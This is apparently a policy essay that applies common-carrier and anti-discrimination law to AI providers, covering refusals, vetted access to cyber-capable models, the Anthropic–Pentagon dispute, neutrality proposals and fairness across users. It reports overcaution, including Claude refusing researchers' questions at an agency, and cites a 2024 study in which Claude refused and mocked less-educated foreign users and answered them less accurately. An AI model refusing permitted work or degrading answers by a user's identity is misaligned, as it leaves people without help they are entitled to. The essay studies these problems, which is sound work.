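Carriers usually escaped blame for illegal goods in a package if they had no reason to suspect them. An AI provider can't claim ignorance as easily, because its system has to process a request to answer it. But although the assistant knows far more than a postal clerk about what a customer has written, it often knows little more about the customer's purpose. A landlord who asks how to open a locked flat may need to reach a burst pipe or may want to search the tenant's belongings. The New York court's rule against acting on mere suspicion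 is still sensible here. The assistant could explain how to arrange emergency access lawfully without teaching the landlord to pick the lock.

How much the service contributes to the harm should also count in deciding whether to refuse it. In 1950 the Florida Supreme Court upheld a law against supplying wire services for gambling, even though newspapers printed racing information too. The telegraph was so much faster that it made illegal bookmaking practical. An assistant that repeats a chemistry textbook's warning about mixing two cleaning products adds almost nothing to what a poisoner could find out, and refusing would mostly turn away students and worried parents. It would contribute far more by correcting the mistakes in somebody's attempt to make a nerve agent.

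Postal officials started with a power to keep fraud and explosives out of the mail and ended up judging newspapers. In 1921 the Supreme Court allowed the Postmaster General to deny cheap postage to the *Milwaukee Leader*, a socialist newspaper that had criticised the war effort, but in 1946 it rejected a similar attempt against *Esquire* magazine. A private provider could also go too far if its staff treated offensive purposes as harmful ones.

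### Refusing for want of capacity

Altman warns of scarce computing capacity, which is the problem of a full inn on a much larger scale. A provider whose processors are all busy cannot serve another user, so a queue or a temporary limit seems reasonable if it applies regardless of who is asking. If the provider always turned tenants away for lack of capacity but never did so to landlords, the lack of capacity would be a pretext.

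An inn has a fixed number of rooms, however, whereas a provider chooses how to divide its processors between answering users and training new models. An innkeeper who kept half the rooms for himself might not be able to honestly call the inn full. But it would be unreasonable to count every processor used for training as available to users, since a provider that never trained a new model would soon have nothing worth offering.

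In a 1922 case, a pipeline company accepted oil only in large batches, saying that small ones would mix with and contaminate the others. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, said the company could have to make reasonable changes to its operations if they would solve the problem. It also noticed that the people who controlled the pipeline controlled its largest shipper, and it rejected the company's explanation. A regulator could apply the same test to an AI provider by asking whether slower replies or a smaller model at busy times would let it keep serving people instead of turning them away.

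### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a test case for the dangerous-goods ground. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access through its Daybreak programme. It therefore restricts use according to both the request and the customer's identity.

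There is a good case for some restriction, because a system that can find weaknesses in software helps attackers as well as the people repairing it. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 as particularly capable of finding and patching vulnerabilities, and called it a national security matter. Vetting customers is an attempt to keep such a tool available to defenders without arming attackers.

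In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of policy, argued for treating access to AI as a right. Allowing providers to refuse customers is in slight tension with that position, but a right of access can have exceptions. The duty to serve has always had them, so a traveller entitled to a train seat could still be refused for carrying dynamite.

OpenAI could also argue that it has never offered advanced cyber functions to the public, so the duty doesn't cover them. Reid's complaint about circularity applies here too, since a provider could avoid any duty by describing whatever it wanted to withhold as a separate service. A better test would be whether the provider separated the service because of a real danger.

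Suppose a large bank and a small hospital both want to use the restricted functions to test their own networks. To prevent misuse, OpenAI could reasonably ask each of them who will have access, whether they own the systems they want to test, and how they will stop an outsider from stealing the login. If both give equally good answers, admitting only the bank because it spends more on other products would be favouritism. Excluding a security firm because it competes with OpenAI would be just as hard to defend.

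Vetting can become favouritism without anyone intending it. A provider starts with organisations it already knows because checking strangers takes time, so its existing customers get to repair their systems first. That is defensible for a trial of a few weeks, but much less so after a year, when a hospital the provider doesn't know has had no way to apply and attackers may have obtained similar tools elsewhere. A published application process with a deadline for decisions would do a lot to prevent this.

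A provider may argue, with some reason, that detailed criteria would teach attackers how to pass. For a capability this dangerous, it may be right to turn away some honest applicants to stop a few dishonest ones. But secrecy about danger has also led to mistakes. The US government doesn't always tell people on its no-fly list why they are there, and those who challenge their listing don't learn whether the review removed them. An outside reviewer who could see the confidential reasons would protect the hospital better, without giving attackers a guide.

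Someone must also be able to test the claim of danger. AT&T once disconnected customers who attached other companies' devices to their telephones, saying it was protecting the network. In *Hush-A-Phone* (1956), a federal appeals court found that the network was not at risk. Outside tests of Astra's capabilities would allow a similar check on OpenAI. If they showed that a restricted function was no more dangerous than tools already on sale, the case for restricting it would be weak.

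### "Any lawful use"

Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, describes the rule for communications carriers as a duty to serve all customers and carry all lawful traffic. The second half of that rule has become a slogan for AI contracts, used to argue that a provider should not forbid anything a legislature has not forbidden.

The best-known test began as a contract negotiation. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the company refused to remove its limits on them. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the Department's contracts,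 according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Accounts of what Anthropic prohibits differ. On CNBC in November, Michael said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would cover much of what a defence contractor does. MeriTalk mentions only the two narrower objections. How reasonable the terms look depends heavily on which account is right, and the public reports don't settle that.

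Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first, along with wider government measures against the company. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Department free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but not to use powers outside the contract to punish the company for refusing.

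On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, which is broader than the law in the California case, which refers to an "adversary". The majority saw no need for malicious intent, though the dissenting judge thought the law required it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the order. The Department had skipped the procedure it owed Anthropic before acting, but the majority called this a harmless error.

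The court had evidence of a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed version. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

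Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling still stands, and the Department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

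None of this established that an AI provider must accept every lawful use. The Department never claimed that Anthropic was a common carrier. It wanted a contract term and excluded Anthropic when it didn't get it. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, a figure no court has confirmed. A provider may be legally free to refuse a lawful use and still lose a lot of money by refusing.

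As a principle, though, "any lawful use" has a lot in its favour. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the United States should defend itself, and Congress can ban autonomous weapons. The same reasoning protects unpopular private customers. In the 1830s, defenders of slavery wanted the post office to keep abolitionist pamphlets out of the South because they believed the pamphlets would cause revolts. An assistant's provider could just as sincerely predict that a political campaign would cause harm, and letting it refuse customers because of such predictions would give it a great deal of power.

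The old grounds for refusal also help Anthropic less than they might seem to. A railway could refuse to carry lawful explosives mainly because they might blow up the train, whereas using Claude for surveillance doesn't injure Claude's other users. When the harm fell on people outside the service, a public authority usually decided whom to exclude, as with sanctions and the no-fly list. The 1940 telegraph case was an exception, but the use in that case was already illegal.

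However, legislatures often act only after people have been hurt. Before Congress restricted automated telephone calls in 1991, such a call could hold a line open after the person who answered had hung up. One prevented a mother from calling an ambulance for her child. Automated calling was lawful, but it would have been strange to require telephone companies to tolerate it until Congress acted. AI capabilities change much faster than telephones did, so dangerous uses will more often be lawful for a time.

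Lawfulness is a weaker limit when the customer is a government. When the police tell a telephone company that a line is being used for illegal gambling, someone other than the customer has judged the use unlawful. With a military contract, the customer's own lawyers are usually the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and the public may not hear about it for years. This doesn't make the company a better judge than the government, but it is a reason for a court or a legislative committee to check the uses that a company would otherwise have refused.

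A reasonable compromise would let a provider exclude a few lawful but dangerous uses if it names them in advance, applies the exclusions to every customer and accepts outside review. A legislature could then overrule the exclusions. Anthropic's two limits, if they are as narrow as MeriTalk reports, come fairly close to this compromise. The Department knew about them before it signed anything and, unlike most customers of a gas monopoly, could look for another supplier.

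That would not address the fear that a model will refuse in the middle of an operation. A commander can plan around a written exclusion but not around an assistant that declines an order it accepted the day before. A provider that wants to prohibit some uses therefore has a strong reason to make its assistant dependable in all the others, and to let the customer test it before lives depend on it.

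## Equal prices, speed and access

A provider that accepts every customer can still treat some of them badly. It might answer one developer's requests in a second and another's in ten, or let a favoured customer use a new model months before anyone else. Similarly, American railways in the nineteenth century carried goods for small farmers but gave large shippers secret rebates that the farmers couldn't get. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, and proposals for AI still borrow from its rules.

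### The test for undue discrimination

Section 2 of the Act made it unlawful for a railway to charge people different amounts for "a like and contemporaneous service" under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Section 3 prohibited "any undue or unreasonable preference or advantage", which covered favours other than a lower price. Section 202(a) of the Communications Act of 1934 applied similar rules to telephone and telegraph companies. It prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in a carrier's charges, practices, facilities and services for "like communication service".

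Suppose two small companies sell deposit-letter tools that run on the same provider's model. The provider owns shares in one, and the other, which is independent, complains that its requests fail more often. Under a rule like section 202(a), a regulator would first check whether both companies buy "like" service. American courts have looked at whether customers regard two services as doing the same job, so the provider couldn't escape the rule by renaming the service it sells to its partner.

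The regulator would then compare the customers. A company that sends a million requests at noon puts more strain on the system than one that sends a few hundred at midnight, so the provider may treat them differently. The provider owning shares in one of them wouldn't justify different treatment, because it doesn't change the cost of serving either company. Next, the regulator needs evidence that the provider treats the two differently, in price or in something else that matters to them, such as how often their requests fail.

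A provider that treats customers differently has to justify it. Lower costs are usually a good reason, but wanting to win a customer from a rival usually isn't. In 1897 the US Supreme Court ruled against a railway that had paid to cart one Pittsburgh merchant's beer from the station to his warehouse while another merchant paid for his own carting. The favoured merchant could have used a competing line with a siding beside his premises. The Court held that the railway could not compete for his business by discriminating against its other customers.

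### Why utilities may sell different tiers

Carriers and utilities can sell several levels of service, since equal terms need not be identical. Railways sold first-class and third-class seats, and some power companies charge less to customers who accept cut-offs during a shortage. In 1892 the Supreme Court allowed a railway to charge parties of ten or more less per person than it charged someone travelling alone on the same train.

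AI providers also sell service tiers, each with its own price, limits, speed or model. A developer whose work can wait may accept slower answers at a lower price, which lets the provider use processors that would otherwise sit idle. The higher tiers help to pay for the system everyone uses. Tiers are compatible with a rule against undue discrimination as long as anyone can buy each one on published terms. A "partner tier" that only companies part-owned by the provider could buy would not meet this condition.

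A provider could also abuse tiers by making the cheap one needlessly bad. Jules Dupuit, a French engineer, complained in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to frighten passengers who could afford second class into paying for it, even though a roof cost very little. Offering a smaller model on a free tier is different, because it is cheaper to run. But if a provider ran the same model for everyone and slowed it down for free users despite having spare capacity, it would be doing what Dupuit described.

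### Windsurf and Cursor

The best-known complaint of discrimination by an AI provider concerns Windsurf, a company whose tool writes and reviews software. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, uses it as the main example. On 5 May 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had reached a deal to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the company's direct access to Claude 3 Sonnet models. Some of Windsurf's users left for competing tools.

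An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a technology conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". As Ramzanali and Rajan point out, Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code, though the company didn't give that as a reason.

Windsurf wanted the same service as other coding tools, so the case depends on whether its expected new owner made it a different kind of customer. A shortage of capacity might have justified cutting everyone's allowance, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. Kaplan's remark explains that choice, but it would be a weak justification under a rule like section 202(a), since a telephone company could hardly disconnect an office because a competitor was about to buy it.

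A better argument for Anthropic might have been that a rival with generous access to a model can use its answers to train a competing one. But a provider can forbid this by contract and watch for signs of it without cutting off people who are using the model to write software. OpenAI never completed the purchase that had led to Windsurf losing access. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. By January 2026, Windsurf was offering Claude models again.

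A similar dispute began in August 2026, when SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but said it would not supply future models in the meantime.

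Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. On 12 November, OpenAI reversed course and extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says that the agreement covers the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and strengthens the protections on how SpaceX uses the models and their outputs. The companies have not disclosed the financial terms. Clubic relays unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public.

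OpenAI had a better justification than Anthropic, because misuse is a recognised ground for refusing service. But it accused Cursor's new sister companies, not Cursor itself, of breaking contracts, and it praised Cursor as a partner of nearly four years. The December agreement suggests that stricter terms could have addressed the concern without a threat to cut off access, though it is hard to be sure without knowing what the new protections are.

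Cursor was also in a stronger position than most developers. It supported models from several companies, and its parent company could bargain with OpenAI. A two-person business with a deposit-letter tool might have lost its customers well before 12 November.

### The Vanderbilt proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want a law against discrimination by companies that sell access to foundation models, and they offer sample text for Congress. It would bind anyone who offers such a model across state or national borders, and anyone who owns or controls such a company, regardless of size. The sample text defines a foundation model as AI technology that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which could include an ordinary spam filter. Elsewhere in the paper they define it more narrowly, as a model that is trained on broad data and that developers can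 adapt to many tasks. The statute should probably use that definition too.

The main rule closely follows section 202(a) in prohibiting unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers. It defines charges to include discounts and free trials, and practices to include speed, rate limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. The rule applies even when the provider owns, has invested in or has a partnership with one of the customers. In the deposit example, the independent company could therefore compare its treatment with that of the company the provider partly owns.

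The draft also bans five specific practices:

- bundling a model with a product that customers don't need in order to use it
- favouring affiliated companies when computing capacity is limited
- charging developers for switching to another model or using several at once
- using a developer's confidential business information to compete with its app
- making access conditional on any of the other banned practices

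Read literally, the ban on bundling would stop a provider from selling an assistant together with online storage, even if customers could also buy each one separately. A narrower ban on forcing customers to buy both would deal with most of the problem.

Providers would have to publish their prices, discounts, and policies on refusing service and on whose requests get priority. This would make secret rebates much harder to give, and developers could check how a provider treated them against its published policies.

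The exceptions let providers refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls and companies on federal sanctions or national-security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want an exception for preventing fraud and security threats, but the sample text seems to contain a drafting mistake. It says that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against malicious activity, when they presumably meant that nothing prevents it from doing so. As written, the exception might not cover a provider that blocked a suspected criminal.

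The proposal is aimed mainly at developers rather than people who use finished assistants. It would not require the letting agency that serves only landlords to open its tool to tenants. It might help a tenant who subscribes directly to a provider's assistant, since the draft doesn't define "customer". It also leaves open whether enforcement would come from federal agencies, state attorneys general or private lawsuits.

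Rules could also come from outside Congress. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argued in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that the EU's Digital Markets Act already contains suitable rules against platforms favouring their own products. But they noted that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

### Neutral Inference

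*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a narrower approach called Neutral Inference. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The proposed duties would apply to a provider only after evidence showed that many products depended on it and would be costly to move to another provider. The provider must also have outperformed close substitutes for a sustained period and be selling its own products in competition with its customers.

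Such a provider would have three duties. It could not give its own products materially better service than it gives similar outside customers, after allowing for differences in cost and risk. It would have to offer similar buyers nondiscriminatory terms and resolve disputes quickly. And if its model chose among outside tools or services, it would have to record which ones were eligible, which one the model selected and whether a commercial relationship affected the choice. This last duty could matter a lot for agents that shop on a user's behalf. The Vanderbilt draft has nothing this specific on it.

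To test for equal service, an auditor would repeatedly measure delays, errors and rejected requests while holding region, load and tier constant. Averages can hide occasional long waits, so Besanson and Celani also look at the slowest requests, using measures such as the 95th-percentile delay, the time within which 95% of requests finish. They suggest investigating a gap of more than 15% in the slowest response times or in rejection rates if it lasts seven days and the provider has not documented an objective reason for it.

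The two proposals differ mainly in when the duties start. The Vanderbilt rule would protect a developer immediately but burden a new provider that needs an exclusive deal with one large customer to pay for its first model. Neutral Inference avoids that problem, but its duties might never apply to anyone. With several strong providers and open models close behind, a regulator could struggle to show that any one company's lead would last. A sensible compromise would require every provider to publish its terms but would apply the stricter duties only to those with many dependent customers.

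### Objections from capacity, investment and antitrust law

Providers sometimes run short of computing capacity, and a neutrality law can affect how they ration it. If capacity falls by a fifth, a provider could cut every customer on a tier by the same proportion. It could also honour guarantees that some customers have paid for, provided others had the chance to buy them. It would be hard to justify exempting its own coding tool from the cuts and making independent tools absorb the whole shortage.

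The Vanderbilt draft is stricter, because it bans any priority for an affiliated customer when capacity is limited. Anthropic's investors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also own the data centres that AI companies need. One of them might supply extra processors on condition that its own products get some of the added capacity. Without the deal nobody would get that capacity, so a ban could leave independent developers worse off. The law should allow the provider to show that such a deal left other customers no worse off.

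A second objection is that providers will invest less in new models if they have to share them with competitors. The proposals don't cap prices, so a provider could still charge enough to recover its costs. But it would lose the advantage of releasing a new model in its own product first, which may be part of the reason to build an expensive model. Developers also invest less if their supplier can cut them off at five days' notice. Nobody seems to have measured either effect well, which is a reason to permit short exclusive launches and be much less tolerant of sudden cut-offs.

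American antitrust law gives developers little help, because it imposes no general duty to supply competitors. The leading case, *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), involved the kind of discrimination that AI developers fear. A customer of a rival telephone company claimed that Verizon had been slow to fill orders from competitors that needed its network. A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share the network, but the Supreme Court held that the complaint did not state an antitrust claim. Besanson and Celani cite the case as a limit on what courts will order. The case is a good reason to pass a statute if developers need protection, but it doesn't show that they need it.

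### Auditing equal service

Suppose an auditor investigates the two makers of deposit-letter tools. Both pay for the same tier, and each sends 10,000 requests in a week. The provider rejects 60 requests (0.6%) from the company it partly owns and 310 (3.1%) from the independent one.

The auditor first has to rule out chance. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another, is

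√(0.006 × 0.994 / 10,000 + 0.031 × 0.969 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.37 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2.1 to 2.9 points, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

That calculation treats rejections as statistically independent. They tend to come in bursts when servers are overloaded, so most of the 310 may have come from a few bad hours. If the bursts made the variance ten times larger, the interval would widen to between about 1.3 and 3.7 points, but the independent company would still clearly have worse service that week.

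The independent company's rejection rate is about five times as high, so the gap also far exceeds the 15% threshold. But a percentage threshold can mislead when rejections are rare. If the rates were 0.6% and 0.7%, the second would be about 17% higher, yet samples of this size could easily produce that difference by chance. An auditor should check both the relative gap and the interval.

The auditor then needs to consider innocent explanations. The independent company may send its requests in sudden spikes that exceed a published per-minute limit, or send them at the busiest time of day. It may use a data centre in a more crowded region, or a different version of the model. Its letters may be longer, and some of its requests may contain programming errors. The auditor also needs to separate requests rejected for lack of capacity from those rejected by safety filters, which might react to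 threats that angry tenants paste into the tool.

The best way to test most of these explanations is to send the same requests from both companies' accounts, in random order, from the same place at the same times. If the gap disappears, the companies' usual traffic probably explains it. If it remains, the provider must be treating the accounts differently and should have to explain why. For example, it might have a published rule that gives new accounts lower limits until they have paid several bills. Such a rule could be reasonable if it also applies to the part-owned company.

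Comparing outside developers with the provider's own assistant is harder. The assistant may run in the same building as the model and share stored data with it, which makes it faster without favouritism. Besanson and Celani would allow for such efficiencies and focus on the gap that remains. A provider might also recognise an auditor's test requests and give them better service than usual, so the auditor should compare the results with the developers' own records.

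### Whether paying users get a stronger advocate

The tenant and the landlord can get equal service at the API and still be unequal, because the landlord may pay for a better model while the tenant uses a free one. If they each send one letter to an independent adjudicator, the difference may not matter much, because the adjudicator can look at the lease and the photographs. It could matter more if their agents negotiate directly over how much of the $1,800 the landlord returns.

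The best evidence that such differences affect real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each to trade their belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then bargained in the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. In the version of the market in which employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

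Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly 12% to 13% of the mean price, which was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

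Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so users of the weaker model couldn't close the gap by telling it to try harder. People also didn't seem to notice the gap. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 as the midpoint, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

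The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading inexpensive items with colleagues, so the results may not carry over to landlords and tenants. The agents also chose which deals to make, and Anthropic acknowledges that this might exaggerate the effect on prices if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. But random assignment of the models makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own model.

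Weaker models have also done worse in simulated bargaining over larger sums. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, with only the seller knowing the wholesale cost. They compared mismatched pairs with a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining against itself. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so property probably accounts for most of the dollar difference.

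Weaker models also made mistakes that would hurt people with little money. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues tested models that are now old, so current free assistants may do much better, but the tenant's disadvantage depends on how far they lag behind current paid ones.

A larger model isn't always a better negotiator. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and bargaining results in the models it tested, except among Google's Gemini models. Buyers' agents did worse in every case when the seller had a monopoly. A landlord who already holds the deposit has a similar advantage, and a better assistant for the tenant can only partly overcome it.

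Some of the benefit of better models may go to both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains and found that more capable models realised more of the total value available and were better at avoiding contracts that would leave them worse off. If the tenant agrees to repair the floor in exchange for most of the deposit, both sides may prefer that to a hearing. A weak assistant might miss this option, leaving both worse off.

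Selling the landlord a better tier would probably pass the test for undue discrimination, because the tenant could buy it on the same terms. But the usual justification for tiers is less convincing here. One train passenger's softer seat doesn't make those in third class arrive later, whereas an advantage that one person buys in a negotiation can directly cost the other money.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, add that the number of agents matters as well as their quality. A company with 500 flats could run hundreds of agents at once to look for reasons to keep deposits, while each tenant has one assistant. They also note that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. Even a mediocre free assistant might narrow the gap for a tenant who could never have afforded a lawyer, though that tenant could still be at a disadvantage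 against the landlord's assistant.

### Universal service and a public assistant

One long-standing aim of telephone regulation is to get service to people the market would leave out. The Communications Act of 1934 set the goal of making telephone service available "so far as possible" to everyone in the United States. American telephone companies pay into a fund that supports service in rural areas that are expensive to serve and gives low-income households a discount. A similar programme for AI could help people pay for an assistant or require large providers to offer a good free tier.

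Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) expect access to get worse without such intervention. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, they argue that shortages of energy and network capacity will lead to rationing through prices and tiers. They say universities already reach some AI services through special network routes that perform better than a private user's connection, and point out that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right of access. But their estimate of future demand assumes that 1.47 billion people's phones each send 60 requests a second at peak times, which seems far too high. The steep fall in the price of older capabilities also makes a general loss of access less likely, though the newest models may stay expensive.

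It is harder to decide how good the guaranteed service should be. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", an entitlement to an agent good enough to be useful, even if other people have better ones. For the tenant, that might mean an assistant that can read a lease, find the deadline for returning the deposit and write a competent letter. A fixed standard would quickly become outdated if landlords' agents kept improving. Regulators would need to test the guaranteed assistant against current paid models from time to time, and raise the standard if it did much worse.

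*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes proposals for credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. This could work in a market with many buyers and sellers, but it wouldn't help the tenant, who has to deal with the landlord holding the deposit.

A government could instead run an assistant itself, so that people who can't pay would not have to rely on a private company's free tier. South Korea's programme achieves some of this by supporting assistants from several private groups. Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services. A public assistant would also be awkward for anyone in a dispute with the government, such as a public housing tenant who wants to know how to get a deposit back.

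For most users, subsidising a choice of assistants therefore looks better than creating a single public assistant. A public service makes more sense for a narrow task where both sides need equal help. A tribunal that handles rental deposits could offer the tenant and the landlord the same capable model, with separate accounts so that neither could see the other's conversation. The landlord could still pay for something better, but the tenant would no longer have to rely on whatever a provider offered for free.

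## Equal quality of answers for different kinds of user

Even if a tribunal gave the tenant and the landlord the same model, one of them could get better answers. A power company supplies the same current to every house on a street, whoever lives there, but an assistant bases its answer on all the text it receives, which may include the user's name, spelling and earlier conversations. Since 2024, researchers have found models that were less accurate, more condescending or more likely to refuse depending on who seemed to be asking.

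A provider can cause this without meaning to, and, as with other failures of conduct, only a test of the answers would reveal it.

### Measuring the difference

The basic experiment asks an assistant the same question while varying the description of the user. A researcher might ask how soon a landlord must return a deposit, introducing the user sometimes as a retired professor and sometimes as a recent immigrant who left school at fourteen. Both introductions name the same city, because the law depends on it. The researcher repeats this with many questions and compares the assistant's accuracy, refusal rate and tone for the two users.

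A test can convey a user's identity in several ways. A short biography states it outright, which allows a clean comparison but is unnatural, since few people introduce themselves before asking about a deposit. A first name is a weaker signal. A sample of someone's real conversations is closer to ordinary use, but it also introduces the topics that person happened to discuss.

Some differences are welcome, such as giving a tenant who asks for plain language shorter sentences than a property lawyer would get. The plain version should still include the landlord's deadline and any penalty for missing it. Leaving out the penalty makes the answer worse, even if it sounds friendly.

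*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a system that removes details about the user that are irrelevant to the question. It then produces a core answer and adapts the style, checking that the content is preserved. For a tenant's question, the system would keep the city, because the law depends on it, but remove the tenant's schooling. In tests on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 3.8% across stated identities before any correction. The information inside the model did not account for the variation, which suggests that the model had the right answer available and sometimes failed to give it.

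A change that the user never requested is harder to judge. An assistant may guess, perhaps correctly, that someone with little schooling wants less detail. But the user can't object to an omission they don't know about, so a sensible default is to give the full answer and offer to simplify it.

### The studies of 2024

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 on common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3-8B, all long since replaced.

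The clearest result came from user biographies that varied education and country but kept the same hobbies and most of the same wording. Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, and 91.7% for an American with little education, but only 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. GPT-4's score barely changed, from 96.2% with no biography to 95.4% for the Iranian with little education.

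Claude also refused to answer foreign users with little education 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Poole-Dayan and her colleagues read the refusals themselves and judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. In one, Claude declined to say when ovulation usually occurs and suggested a subject closer to the user's interests, such as fishing or old cars.

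The other results are less consistent. Every one of these biographies lowered Llama's science score, from 88.7% to between 66% and 77%, and the score for the highly educated American was among the lowest at 67.4%. But Llama scored slightly better with six other biographies, adapted from those of real PhD students, than with none, so something in the wording of the first set may have caused the drop. On the misconception questions, Llama did better for the Iranian with little education than with no biography. The invented biographies were also close to caricature, with one user explaining that he "didn't get much schoolin'". The study is good evidence that a model can treat users very differently, but weak evidence of how often this happened to real users.

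In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether a user's first name alone affects the answers they get. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. The researchers sent the same real prompts to six OpenAI models under different first names associated with men or women and with four racial groups. A language model then rated the answers on accuracy, clarity and other qualities. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race.

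They also looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Since a model may give either answer by chance, they subtracted the rate at which answers reversed the stereotype. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% over ordinary English prompts. It rose above 2% when the older GPT-3.5 wrote stories, a task that leaves a model more freedom. The final stage of training, which rewards answers people prefer, reduced the biases compared by a factor of roughly three to twelve.

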